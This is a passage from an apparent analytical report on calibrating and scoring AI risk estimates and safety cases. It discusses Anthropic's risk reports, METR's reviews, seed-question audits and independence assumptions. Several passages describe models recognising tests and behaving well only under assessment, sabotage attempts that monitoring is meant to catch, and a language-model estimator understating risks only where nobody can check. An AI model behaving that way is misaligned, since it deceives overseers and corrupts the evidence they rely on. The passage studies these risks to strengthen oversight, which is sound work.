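The third row assumes a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of inputs, to allow for errors with a shared cause. The row's mean shouldn't be taken literally, because about 70% of it comes from a 1% chance that the damage is above $100 billion a year, and few experts would defend that part of the curve. SaferAI avoids such tails by fitting curves with a fixed upper end, but these curves understate the tail if the true damage can be higher. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, and suggest modelling it separately.

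Twenty seed questions are also too few to determine exactly how much wider the experts' intervals should be. Ten hits out of 20 are compatible with true coverage from 27% to 73%. If true coverage is 73%, the intervals need to be only 1.5 times as wide. With independent inputs, that gives a mean of about $330 million and a 7% chance of exceeding the limit. The audit therefore gives strong evidence that 1.2% is too low, but only a rough idea of the right figure.

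The company can respond by measuring how often attacks succeed. Suppose it runs 1,000 realistic attacks on test networks and 30 succeed. The experts' interval of 2.5% to 10% contains the measured 3%, so its log interval score is just its width, 0.6. Replacing the widened estimate with the measurement gives the last row of the table, where the mean is back under the limit. Jackson and colleagues recommend this kind of partial validation, in which experiments test one component of a risk model when nobody can test the whole. However, if real businesses have weaker defences than the test networks, 3% is too low and the mean may still be over the limit.

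These totals don't yet include the worldwide attack. It adds $27 million a year with Narrow's mean probability of 2.7 in 100,000, and $460 million with Wide's 46 in 100,000. If the regulator accepts Wide's estimate, expected damage is about $900 million, which is close to the limit, and half of that comes from the one input that nobody can check directly.

A year later, the auditor can score the inputs for groups, attempts and damage. The total is harder to score because expected damage is an average over possible years, only one of which will happen. The auditor should therefore also ask for an interval for the damage a named source will report next year.

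### Putting numbers on a safety case

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe proposals that assign a probability to each smaller claim in a safety case and combine the probabilities into an overall confidence level. One framework combines evidence about threats with evidence about safeguards to estimate the risk itself. Simple ways of combining the probabilities often assume that the arguments are independent, which they rarely are.

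How much this matters depends on the structure of the argument. Suppose a safety case needs five claims to be true and the assessor is 98% confident in each. If the claims are independent, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one is false. If they may be dependent, the chance could be anywhere from 2% to 10%.

Suppose a company has three safeguards that each miss 5% of attacks, and an attack does harm only if it gets past all three. If the misses are independent, about 1 attack in 8,000 gets through. If the same attacks beat all three safeguards, 1 in 20 gets through, which is 400 times as many. Reviewers should therefore be most suspicious of the independence assumption where a case relies on safeguards backing each other up.

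Scorers can treat each of the smaller claims as a yes-or-no forecast if someone later finds out whether it was true. One safety case has too few claims to test calibration, but a regulator could collect claims from many. If companies made 50 independent claims with well-calibrated 98% confidence, one would be false on average, and the chance of five or more being false would be only 0.3%. Claims about what a model cannot do are good candidates because outsiders can retest them with better tools.

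### What would make "low" scorable

Companies often state their conclusions in words rather than numbers. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of misaligned actions by Anthropic's models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". A model is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developer did not intend. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A reader can't tell from these words alone whether the risk had doubled or risen tenfold.

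Small differences in how people read such words can change a risk estimate tenfold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from unnoticed pervasive misalignment "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader who takes these to mean 1% and 80% gets a 0.2% chance that such misalignment exists and that nothing would stop the harm. A reader who takes them to mean 5% and 60% gets 2%.

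Four weaker claims support the "very unlikely" judgment, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". Suppose these mean 20% and 35%, and that the argument for each claim would, on its own, lower a person's probability from 50% to that figure. If the four arguments are independent, together they lower it to 1.8%. If they all share one weakness, and the other three therefore add nothing to the strongest, it stays at 20%. A shared weakness is quite possible here, because a model that recognises tests could behave well in several kinds of assessment. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its analysis that it may have underestimated this ability.

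The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but the published text has no redactions.

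The doubt about detection is more informative than the agreement. Suppose someone starts with a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the assessment always returns "low" when the risk is low. If it would miss a high risk half the time, a "low" result leaves about a 5% chance that the risk is high. If it would miss a high risk only one time in 20, the chance falls to about 0.6%. Readers therefore need the miss rate to judge how much a "low" result should change their estimate.

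The word "low" can also hide a large disagreement, since someone who thinks a risk is 1 in 100 and someone who thinks it is 1 in 10,000 might both call it low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

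American aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. To make a claim about AI scorable, a company would have to give a probability, name the models and period covered, describe the event precisely, and say who will decide whether it has happened. For example, it could give a 1 in 1,000 chance that, by the end of next July, an independent panel finds that one of the named models acted without authorisation and caused more than $1 billion of damage.

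Even that forecast would take far too long to test by itself, so the company should add forecasts that resolve sooner, such as a 90% interval for the share of planted sabotage attempts that its monitoring will catch in the next test, or the probability that outside testers will find a dangerous capability that its own staff missed. It should also say when the claim expires. Jackson and colleagues suggest recording the assumptions behind each estimate and updating the estimate when an assumption fails or a much more capable model appears.

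### Objections to scoring risk estimates

Critics often say that numerical risk estimates are falsely precise. The report by Jackson and colleagues draws on a workshop of 22 experts, some of whom doubted that detailed models are justified when the data are poor, since the detail can create a false sense of accuracy. The critics are right about a bare figure like the $214 million in the audit, but the auditor found that the company's intervals were too narrow by scoring them. The workshop participants hoped that combining several weak sources of evidence would at least give estimates to the nearest order of magnitude. Rough totals can also be enough to choose between safeguards, because two risk models may give different totals for the damage and still rank the safeguards in the same order.

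Missing scenarios are a more serious problem. If a risk model covers only some of the ways harm could happen, its total is closer to a lower bound on the risk, however well the experts estimate the inputs. Jackson and colleagues note that such a total can still be useful for comparing safeguards but is poorly suited to showing that a system is safe.

An auditor can measure part of the gap by checking how many of last year's incidents fit one of the model's scenarios. The auditor can also use the standard Good–Turing estimate of how often new types will appear, which divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of incidents. If 40 incidents include six types that occurred only once, the next incident has about a 15% chance of being a new type. The estimate doesn't measure how much damage the new type will do, so it can't rule out a missing scenario that is worse than all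 of the model's scenarios.

Assessors can also cheat by choosing easy seed questions or dropping the ones they got wrong. Suppose an expert's 90% intervals contain the truth only 60% of the time. About 24 of 40 intervals will then contain the answer, and the company can publish 20 of those and report perfect coverage. In the audit, this would have kept the estimated chance of being over the limit at 1.2% instead of 18%.

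The remedy is for someone else to draw the questions at random from a large pool and publish every answer. Jackson and colleagues argue that no organisation should both help a developer with a risk model and audit it, and choosing the seed questions is part of the audit. The auditor can check how hard the questions are by also scoring a simple forecast, such as last year's value with an interval based on past changes. If the experts don't score better than that forecast, their good coverage isn't evidence of skill.

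Using language models as estimators may be circular, because they may share the blind spots of the systems they assess. A capable model might even deliberately bias its answers. Anthropic's report already includes a review by Claude of its misalignment assessment. The evidence so far doesn't show that models consistently understate AI risk, since Sonnet 4.5 gave lower estimates than the human experts on SaferAI's quantities and Opus 4.1 gave higher ones. But good scores on seed questions can't rule out deliberate understatement, because a model would also score well if it answered honestly whenever someone could check and understated only the risks that nobody can check.

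Using several models from different developers helps with ordinary errors and shows how much the result depends on the choice of model. If the audit used each model panel's figures for groups and attempts instead of its own, the median damage would be $105 million with GPT-5.1 and $2 billion with Opus 4.1, on opposite sides of the limit. An auditor who sees a gap like this should give the question to human experts or find a way to measure the quantity.

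A prize for first place can reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. If Wide's beliefs are right, a forecaster who shares them can beat an honest rival 63% of the time by giving Narrow's interval. A payer could instead offer $1,000 minus $100 for every point of penalty. The honest interval would then earn $500 on average, and Narrow's would earn $240.

The interval score has no maximum, so a very bad miss could leave the forecaster owing money. Setting a minimum payment of zero would reduce the penalty for the worst misses and restore some of the incentive to report overly narrow intervals. A higher base fee and a smaller deduction per point make zero payments less common, but they also weaken the incentive to forecast carefully.
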